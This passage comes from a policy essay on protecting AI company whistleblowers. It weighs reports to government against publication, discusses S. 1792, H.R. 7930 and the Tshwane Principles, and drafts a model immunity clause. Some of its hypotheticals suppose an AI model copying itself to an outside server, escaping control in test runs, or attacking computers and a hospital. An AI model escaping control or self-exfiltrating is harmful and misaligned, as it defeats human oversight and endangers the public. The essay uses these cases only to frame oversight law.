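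The problem gets worse when many people hold the same secret. Suppose 100 employees know a secret that would be disastrous to publish, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that publishing it is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real employees talk to each other, and most would never publish a secret even if they thought it was safe, so the actual chance of publication would be lower. But the person who publishes will tend to be the one who most underestimates the harm.

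This is a serious objection to letting insiders publish whatever they think is safe. It is a much weaker objection to letting them report to the government, because the insider doesn't have to decide whether the public should know. She only needs good reason to think there is a danger, and officials with access to other evidence can decide what to do. Having many potential reporters is then an advantage, since only one of the 100 has to recognise the danger.

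Company executives are also imperfect judges. They know more than any single employee, but they have money at stake and may confuse harm to the company with harm to the public.

### Spies and disgruntled staff

Beri and Baker found that a grudge was part of the motive in at least a third of their 30 whistleblower cases, though they had too little information to judge nine of them. A grudge doesn't make a report false, and all of these people had made reports that produced some result. EU law ignores a whistleblower's motives for much the same reason. But because the sample leaves out failed reports, it cannot show how many angry employees make things up.

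Nicholas Andersen, a former US cybersecurity official, told the House subcommittee that Chinese intelligence services hack companies and also recruit insiders. An exemption for reports to American officials would not protect a spy who delivered files to a foreign government, even if she also sent a regulator a copy as cover. It might help a spy whom the company caught before she delivered anything, because she could claim that she was collecting evidence. But Linwei Ding was convicted despite offering a similar excuse. A genuine whistleblower could support the claim by showing how little she had taken.

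If the exemption covered publication, a spy could post secrets online as a "safety warning" for whoever she spies for to read. Similarly, LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, companies could steal one another's weights by hiring the right employees. This objection is close to decisive against an exemption for publishing technical secrets, but it barely applies to one for confidential reports.

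### Whether confidential channels are enough

"Confidential channels" can mean a company's own hotline or a government office that keeps disclosures secret. There is little good evidence that company channels are enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the policies of eight AI companies. Five received no points for provisions specific to AI safety, and none received any for independent audits or for regular training of all staff. Some zeros may mean only that a company had published too little to earn a point, but that is also a problem for people who want to know their rights before applying for a job.

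Even the companies with detailed policies have conflicts of interest. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against any complaint. AIWI's *Call on AI companies* reported that five of the six companies it was following had not published their whistleblowing policies. When AIWI campaigned for publication, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

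Beri and Baker's cases also offer some evidence that internal channels often fail. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. The evidence is limited because the cases are famous ones, so they leave out employees whose managers quickly fixed the problem. Internal channels may work most of the time, but a safety exemption is meant for the cases where they fail.

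A secure government office would answer most of these complaints. LawAI argues that it could also ease companies' worries about trade secrets, especially if the law protected only reports to that office. But opponents of an exemption can't rely on such an office without accepting part of the case for an exemption. If a leak law made it a crime to give the government a company's secrets without the company's consent, people could legally report those secrets to the office only if the law exempted such reports.

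The office would also need enough people. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC had only 30 to 50 staff to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office could instead receive very few reports, each of which might need an expert and an answer within hours.

Some politicians distrust even confidential disclosure. Darrell Issa, who chaired the House hearing, said that a protective order, in which a court restricts who may see a secret, was "just a promise". He was objecting to rules that force companies to hand over secrets, but the same distrust would apply to secrets that whistleblowers give to officials.

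### Disagreements about facts and about risk

The objections differ greatly in strength depending on who receives the information.

| Objection | Reports to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen knowledge can cause a catastrophe | Applies if someone hacks the office or an official leaks | Applies directly to technical details |
| An insider cannot judge the harm | Weak, because officials decide what happens next | Strong |
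| Spies and disgruntled staff would claim the exemption | Costs staff time and may complicate some prosecutions | Strong, because a foreign government can read whatever anyone posts |
| Confidential channels are enough | Does not apply to government channels, which may need the exemption | Strong if those channels work |

Much of the dispute is about facts that researchers could in principle establish. They could ask AI employees whether they have kept quiet about a danger and what they feared, and security experts could test how well a government office protects the reports it receives. The likelihood that AI will cause a catastrophe is harder to establish. Villasenor told Congress that he did not regard AI as an existential threat, while Toner took seriously the companies' own warnings that their systems might escape human control. Someone who agrees with Villasenor will see less to gain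 from an exemption, but should also be less afraid that a leak would cause a catastrophe.

People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose, using invented figures, that everyone believed exempting reports to the government would prevent one serious accident over ten years but create a 2% chance that spies would steal something disastrous from the office receiving the reports. A person who considered the theft ten times as bad as the accident would support the exemption, because 2% of ten is less than one, while a person who considered it 100 times as bad would oppose it, because 2% of 100 is two. If letting insiders publish technical secrets would prevent one more accident but carry a 30% chance of the same disaster, both people would oppose it, since even the first would expect to lose three times as much as she gained. A person can therefore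 consistently want to exempt reports to the government and still want to punish some publication.

People also disagree morally about who should bear the risk of mistakes. Without an exemption, an insider could go to prison for reporting a real danger, but an exemption could cause a company to lose a valuable secret because an employee made an honest mistake. Imprisoning someone for a correct warning seems clearly worse when the only recipient was an official with a duty to keep the secret.

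A ban on publication is hardest to justify when the government already knows about the danger and is doing nothing. An insider then has no better official to tell, and a warning alone usually gives an attacker little help. The case for letting her publish the warning is much stronger than the case for letting her publish the test report behind it. But officials may be working on the problem without telling her, so she could easily mistake a slow response for inaction.

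## How an exemption could be written

Congress could exempt confidential reports about AI dangers in one section of a law, but that section would have to override several secrecy laws without giving people who steal secrets a legal defense. The most useful templates are four proposals with narrower aims.

LawAI's guide to designing AI whistleblower legislation is mainly about protection from retaliation. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, July 2026), written for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, proposes amendments to S. 1792 that are also mainly about retaliation. A House bill, H.R. 7930, would create a public-interest defence for people who leak government secrets. The Tshwane Principles (*Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information*, 2013) cover disclosures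 by public employees. Twenty-two organisations, including Amnesty International, helped to draft the principles, which do not bind any government.

### Immunity, a defence or protection from retaliation

S. 1792 offers the most modest form of exemption, protection from retaliation. It would stop an employer from firing an insider for a report, but not from suing her over the secrets in it. Because it protects only a "lawful act", a new leak law could remove even that protection by making the report illegal.

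Gitau and colleagues would make the penalties for retaliation much heavier. A company could face a civil penalty of up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues expect the criminal penalties to work mainly as a deterrent, but these penalties are harder to defend than the fine because they might also deter managers from disciplining someone who had been careless with secrets.

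Other amendments deal with how AI companies pressure staff. Gitau and colleagues would expressly include equity in the bill's double back pay. They cite self-reported data that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a company punished someone within 90 days of their report, a court would presume retaliation unless the company proved otherwise. They would also ban agreements that discourage reports, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does. Sayidali and colleagues note that one case under that rule ended in an $18 million penalty.

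The amendments would not help a researcher whose company sued her for disclosing a trade secret, because they add no immunity and leave the words "lawful act" in the bill.

A public-interest defence would help some people who face prosecution. On March 12, 2026, Representative Rashida Tlaib introduced H.R. 7930, the *Daniel Ellsberg Press Freedom and Whistleblower Protection Act of 2026*. The bill would let a person charged under section 793 or 798 of the Espionage Act argue that she acted to reveal a violation of law, serious mismanagement or abuse, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It would also give her the right to testify about her purpose.

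The bill would also narrow the offences. For most leaks, prosecutors would have to prove a specific intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. They could charge only people who had official access to classified information and had signed a nondisclosure agreement. *Tlaib Introduces Bill to Protect Whistleblowers and Journalists*, from Rep. Tlaib's office, describes those who could be charged, apart from foreign agents, as government employees, but the bill's text would also cover AI company staff with clearances. An engineer without a clearance who revealed a weakness in a cipher would no longer risk a charge under section 798.

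The defence in H.R. 7930 has serious gaps for AI insiders. It would not apply to trade secret theft, export violations or any new AI leak offence outside those two sections. It also requires the defendant to have acted for the purpose of "disclosing to the public". Read literally, it would protect a contractor who gave classified test results to a newspaper but not one who gave them privately to a member of Congress, which would probably do less harm.

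*The Public Interest Defense* (Thoelecke, 2026) surveys more careful versions of the defence. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, would require the leaker to have reasonably believed that the exposed conduct was illegal or involved systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance, and to have used reasonable means to limit the harm from the leak. The government could then defeat the defence only with clear and convincing evidence that the harm was specific, imminent and substantial, and outweighed the expected benefits. Heidi Kitrosser, a law professor at Northwestern University, would have judges weigh the harm themselves instead of deferring to officials' claims. A weaker option would leave the conviction in place but let the judge consider these factors at sentencing.

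Even Benkler's version gives an insider little certainty before leaking, because a judge could consider whether the courts, Congress or the executive later took corrective action.

Immunity is more certain than a defence, because a court can dismiss the case before trial. It works best if the company has to prove that the disclosure fell outside the conditions, as under the EU's Whistleblower Directive. The Tshwane Principles combine immunity for disclosures that meet their conditions with a public-interest defence for those that don't. AI insiders need the same structure, so that people who report to the right office know they are safe and people who make an honest mistake about the procedure still have a defence in court.

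The immunity would also have to cover contracts, export controls and any leak offence created later, as well as trade secret law. It should state that an exempt disclosure is lawful, which would settle the argument over "lawful act" in S. 1792.

### Which dangers and which secrets

S. 1792 protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. The sponsors seem to have chosen this wording deliberately, because *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Sen. Coons's office, describes the bill in similar terms. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase. They argue that it makes the whistleblower prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, that no federal whistleblower law defines an appropriate response, and that an employer could defend itself by citing any response, however cosmetic. For example,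 a company could hold one meeting about an escaping model, keep using the model, and say that it had responded.

They are right, and the deletion would place little burden on careful companies. Courts have interpreted the remaining words, "substantial and specific danger", for decades.

Gitau and colleagues would also protect reports that a company broke a state law on AI, since states have passed more such laws than Congress has. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* proposes also protecting reports that a company failed to follow its own safety and security protocols. This could encourage companies to write vague protocols, because detailed ones would give staff more to report. Protecting reports of state-law violations would achieve much of the same result without that incentive, because SB 53 already requires large developers to follow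 the safety frameworks they publish.

A list of particular kinds of catastrophe will leave some out. In commenting on an early draft of SB 53, LawAI gave the example of a model that helps terrorists build and use conventional explosives. The final law doesn't cover that danger either, however many people it threatens. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a companion guide to the July amendments, therefore recommends protecting reports of danger whatever its cause.

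A company cares more about what kind of secret an exemption lets insiders disclose than about what kind of danger they report. Wilson and colleagues would let insiders take trade secrets to oversight bodies, with no special rule for the most dangerous ones. Their proposal is simple, but it would protect an employee who gave a copy of a model's weights to a government office that could not store them safely. An exemption that excluded all "technical information" would be too narrow, because it would exclude most test results.

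The Tshwane Principles suggest a compromise. They oppose criminal penalties for public disclosures by public employees, but say that any such penalties should cover only narrow categories that the law clearly defines, such as technological data about nuclear weapons. Model weights and working attack code are similarly specific, and an insider can usually recognise them. The exemption could exclude disclosure of either but still protect an insider who tells the office that they exist and where the company keeps them. The office would then need the power to order the company to preserve them, because her report might otherwise lead the company to delete the evidence.

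This line will sometimes be hard to draw. A description of a mathematical flaw in a cipher is not attack code, but a skilled reader could use it to write some. Such reports should be exempt only if they go to officials with the right clearance.

### Officials who can receive secrets

The existing trade secret immunity covers a confidential disclosure to any federal, state or local official. This gives insiders broad protection, but it would also protect someone who gave a training method to a county clerk. S. 1792 has a better list, which consists of regulators, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress, though few of them have the staff to judge a report about AI.

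LawAI recommends a formal reporting process with a hotline or a designated office, and cites railway and road transport laws that require an agency to set one up. It would choose an agency that already handles AI security information, and at the time it suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. But the Bureau also enforces export controls, so an insider without immunity from export charges would have reason to worry that her report would be used to prosecute her.

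Ganz and Koch add that the recipients must have technical AI expertise and protect the whistleblower's identity. They want deadlines like the EU's for answering reports, because people who expect nothing to happen tend not to report. The EU's three-month deadline is too long if a model is already attacking other people's computers, so an AI law should require a much faster first assessment.

The office's staff would also need security clearances, because an insider may not know that her evidence includes classified information. She can't check an official's clearance herself, so the statute should name the office, make the government responsible for staffing it with cleared people, and protect her if she reports to it in good faith. The Tshwane Principles support this approach. They say that an employee's duty of secrecy should not prevent her from giving information to an independent oversight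 body, and that doing so should not count as a breach of any law or contract. They also accept security vetting for the overseers, preferably by an agency that the overseers do not supervise.

A single office is easy to secure, but a president could disable it by dismissing its head or cutting its staff, so Congress should be a second recipient. Members of Congress could, however, make disclosures public in official proceedings, where the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and had them placed in its record. An exemption could therefore let insiders give members warnings and test results but share training methods only with the office.

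None of the four proposals sets up a confidential channel to a foreign AI safety institute. The simplest solution is to let the American office share a report with an allied institute, so that the insider doesn't have to judge which foreign governments are safe to tell. This would not help if the American office itself were blocking the report.

### How sure the insider must be

Suppose a security engineer reports that a model appears to have copied itself to an outside server, but the log she relied on turns out to record a routine backup. A law that required a real danger would not protect her, while one that required only good faith would protect her even if no competent engineer would have made the mistake.

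Most of the proposals use some form of reasonable belief standard. Ganz and Koch define this as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. Their definition suits AI because it would not hold the engineer to the standard of a specialist in deceptive models. Experts disagree widely about the risks of advanced AI, so a drafter should make clear that the engineer needs only a belief that a reasonable expert could hold, not one most experts share.

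The Tshwane Principles go further in her favour. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information "tends to show" wrongdoing, which includes dangers to public health and safety, but she doesn't have to supply supporting evidence. Her motive is irrelevant unless someone proves that she knew the disclosure was untrue. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* notes that S. 1792 would not protect intentionally false reports either.

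H.R. 7930 is less clear, because its test is what the defendant meant to disclose, and it does not state whether the danger must have been real or her belief reasonable. A court might acquit someone who sincerely believed an absurd theory, or convict someone whose sensible warning proved mistaken. An AI exemption should also leave out the word "solely", which appears in the existing trade secret immunity and lets a company attack an insider's motives instead of answering her report.

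### How much she may take

S. 1792, the July amendments and H.R. 7930 contain no specific rule on how many documents an insider may copy. A defendant could therefore in principle rely on H.R. 7930's defence after publishing thousands of irrelevant files. Courts would have to decide how much copying to allow, as they did inconsistently in the cases of Timothy Loftus and Mary Cafasso.

A fixed limit on how much an insider may disclose would be clear but useless, because one file can hold a model's weights, while proof that managers ignored a danger may be spread over 50 short emails. The Tshwane Principles and the EU directive instead limit disclosure to what is reasonably necessary to reveal the wrongdoing. That standard can be hard to follow, because an insider may have to quickly choose what to disclose before she knows which pages an investigator will need.

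Suppose she gives the office 40 pages, of which 36 help to show the danger and four describe an unrelated product. If the test applied to the whole disclosure, she could lose her immunity because of those four pages. The Tshwane Principles avoid this in their rules on publication, which protect someone who also releases irrelevant documents unless the harm outweighs any public interest in disclosure. An AI exemption should protect confidential reports at least as well, since extra pages do less damage there. It could treat documents as lawfully obtained if she could open them in her normal work and reasonably believed they were relevant, and leave hacking and bypassing access controls as separate offences.

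### Employees, outside testers and people on visas

S. 1792 would leave many outside testers without protection from retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom an AI company has given access to a non-public system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also replace "individual" with "person", which in American law includes organisations. A testing group could then sue in its own name if a company cut it off to punish it for a report.

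An exemption that covers employees of subsidiaries and contractors would have good precedents. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act originally protected employees of public companies, and the Labor Department read it so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases failed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries in 2010. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* that it also protected employees of a public company's contractors.

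The written-agreement test is too narrow and too broad. It would leave out an academic who finds a danger in a public model without the company's invitation. Sayidali and colleagues worry that companies can use their terms of service to cut off such researchers when their findings are inconvenient. But the test could cover a corporate customer that had early access to a model and wanted to keep it. The customer might complain to a regulator about a danger just before its trial ended, then claim that the company ended the trial in retaliation. A court could still reject the claim if the company showed that it ended every trial on the same date.

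Immunity doesn't raise this problem, because nobody has to identify the whistleblower's employer. A law can exempt anyone who makes a qualifying report and separately list who can sue for retaliation.

Ganz and Koch would extend protection from retaliation to people who help a whistleblower and to people the company wrongly suspects of being one. They would also expressly protect "duty speech", the reports people make as part of their jobs. Otherwise a company could argue that a safety tester who reported a failure was only doing her job and had not blown the whistle.

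Foreign staff need further protection, because losing a job can also mean losing the right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues would treat withdrawing visa sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation. If the employee credibly showed that she was at risk, the government would have to let her stay and work for up to two years, and could renew this permission while her complaint was pending. The law could attract some weak complaints from people who wanted to extend their stay, but without it many of the researchers best placed to notice a danger would risk much more than their American colleagues by reporting it.

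### When she may publish

S. 1792 does not protect disclosures to the press. Bullock and Arnold think this limit is sensible because of the risk to trade secrets. Under a complete ban, however, an insider can do nothing if officials ignore her.

Gitau and colleagues would protect publication if any of these conditions held:

- she had already reported through an internal or external channel, and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable period;
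- she reasonably believed that there was an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
- she reasonably believed that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

In their guide, issued the same month, Ganz and Koch, who also worked on these amendments, advise against protecting publication. They accept that international best practice protects it in cases of grave danger or persistent inaction, but consider such protection unprecedented in the United States. The amendments acknowledge the lack of precedent but justify the protection on the grounds that AI companies describe their own technology as unprecedented. There is some American precedent, since Robert MacLean won his case under the law on federal employees after warning a reporter. But most laws for private companies contain no similar protection, and a publication clause could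 easily lose a bill votes.

The amendments' conditions are also too loose. A whistleblower could complain only to her manager, get no adequate answer and go to a newspaper without telling the government. The condition on retaliation would excuse almost anyone from reporting first, since well over half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation. The conditions also don't limit how much a whistleblower may publish, although a court might rely on the phrase "lawful act" elsewhere in the bill to refuse protection to someone who published trade secrets.

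The Tshwane Principles have similar conditions but add two limits. The insider may publish only what is reasonably necessary to reveal the wrongdoing, and must reasonably believe that the public interest in publication outweighs the harm. Thoelecke would require a person charged under the Espionage Act to show that she had tried the official channels or that trying them would have been futile. H.R. 7930 has no such requirement and no test for weighing the harm.

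The July amendments would not protect the publication of classified information. The Tshwane Principles would protect it under certain conditions, because governments sometimes classify information to hide wrongdoing. Congress is much more likely to accept an exemption that excludes classified information. To stop officials from suppressing a warning by classifying it, the law could exclude only information that was already classified when the insider obtained it.

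The best version would require the whistleblower to report to the government first unless the danger was imminent or she had specific evidence that officials would conceal it. It would set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, and would protect her only for publishing the warning and a summary of the evidence. Training methods, weights and attack details would stay secret even if every official had failed to address the danger.

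### Proposals since September 2026

Congress made little progress on this in the autumn. In a September 16 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards, independent audits and room for stronger state laws. The coalition called these the minimum and listed whistleblower protections separately, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". By September 29 bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the election.

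Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework on October 7. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles, including federal safety standards and continuous testing, none of which mentions whistleblowers. Her plan would still make whistleblowing easier, because once a standard is binding, an insider can report a breach as a violation of law. On November 30, a Senate bill on whistleblowing by contractors was on the House's schedule, according to Newsroom America (2026).

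### The researcher's choices under three designs

The researcher from the earlier example has a bare warning, test results, a description of the training method, and the weights with working attack details. She believes the model is dangerous but does not believe anyone has broken the law. Nothing she holds is classified, and no government letter restricts the model.

The first design is existing US law. The second adds an immunity for confidential reports to government, which might read:

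> Notwithstanding any other law or any contract, no person is criminally or civilly liable for disclosing information in confidence to the AI Reporting Office or a member of Congress, if the person reasonably believes that it shows a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Such a disclosure is lawful. This section covers only information reasonably necessary to show the violation or danger. It covers training methods only in disclosures to the Office, and it does not cover model weights or working attack code.

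The third design also lets her publish the warning and a summary of the test results as a last resort, under the conditions suggested above. Sending them to a foreign safety institute counts as publication under this design, since it would be odd to let her tell a newspaper but not the institute.

The table covers only her legal liability. Protecting her job would require a separate ban on retaliation. Every entry is the author's interpretation, because no court has ruled on a disclosure of this kind and Congress has enacted neither of the new designs. "Regulator" means the new office in the second and third designs.

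| Recipient | Item | Existing law | Confidential reports to government | Publication as a last resort too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | All four | No liability if he may see them | No change | No change |
| Regulator | Warning | Contract claim possible | Immune | Immune |
| Regulator | Test results | Civil suit possible | Immune | Immune |
| Regulator | Training method | Civil suit likely | Immune if needed to show the danger | Immune if needed to show the danger |
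| Regulator | Weights and attack details | Civil suit likely, charges possible | No change | No change |
| Member of Congress | Warning | Contract claim possible | Immune | Immune |
| Member of Congress | Test results | Civil suit possible | Immune | Immune |
| Member of Congress | Training method | Civil suit likely | No change | No change |
| Member of Congress | Weights and attack details | Civil suit likely, charges possible | No change | No change |
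| Foreign safety institute | Warning | Contract claim possible | No change | Immune as a last resort |
| Foreign safety institute | Test results | Civil suit likely, charges possible | No change | Immune for a summary, as a last resort |
| Foreign safety institute | Training method | Civil suit likely, charges possible | No change | No change |
| Foreign safety institute | Weights and attack details | Civil suit likely, charges possible | No change | No change |
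| Journalist | Warning | Contract claim possible | No change | Immune as a last resort |
| Journalist | Test results | Civil suit likely | No change | Immune for a summary, as a last resort |
| Journalist | Training method | Civil suit likely | No change | No change |
| Journalist | Weights and attack details | Civil suit likely, charges possible | No change | No change |

The most valuable change is in the entry for giving test results to a regulator. Existing law would probably give her immunity if she suspected a crime, but not if she suspected only a danger. Both new designs protect her in either case. They also protect the bare warning from a contract claim, which matters because she may not be able to afford even a lawsuit she would win.

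The training method is a harder case. If the test results already prove that the model escapes, the immunity would not cover sending the method. If the office can't tell whether the danger will recur without knowing how the company trained the model, she can send the relevant part. A cautious insider would send the results first and let the office ask for more. She would have no immunity for giving the method to a member of Congress, but the member could refer her to the office.

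The two new designs differ only in whether they protect her for telling the foreign institute or the journalist. Suppose she reports on March 1 that the model escaped in 12 of 200 runs. The office acknowledges the report but takes no action by March 31, and the company is still using the model. Under the second design she can go to a member of Congress, but she risks a lawsuit if she gives the results to anyone outside government. Under the third she can give that figure to a journalist or the British institute and say that the company kept using the model. She can't hand over the full report with the prompts and tools, because that could help someone repeat the attacks.

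The office might have been working on the problem in secret throughout March. The statute could therefore let the office extend the deadline once, by 30 days, if it told her in writing that it was acting. If the model attacked a hospital on March 10, she would not have to wait for either deadline, but a court could later decide that her belief in an imminent danger was unreasonable. She would then have to rely on a public-interest defence, if Congress had included one.
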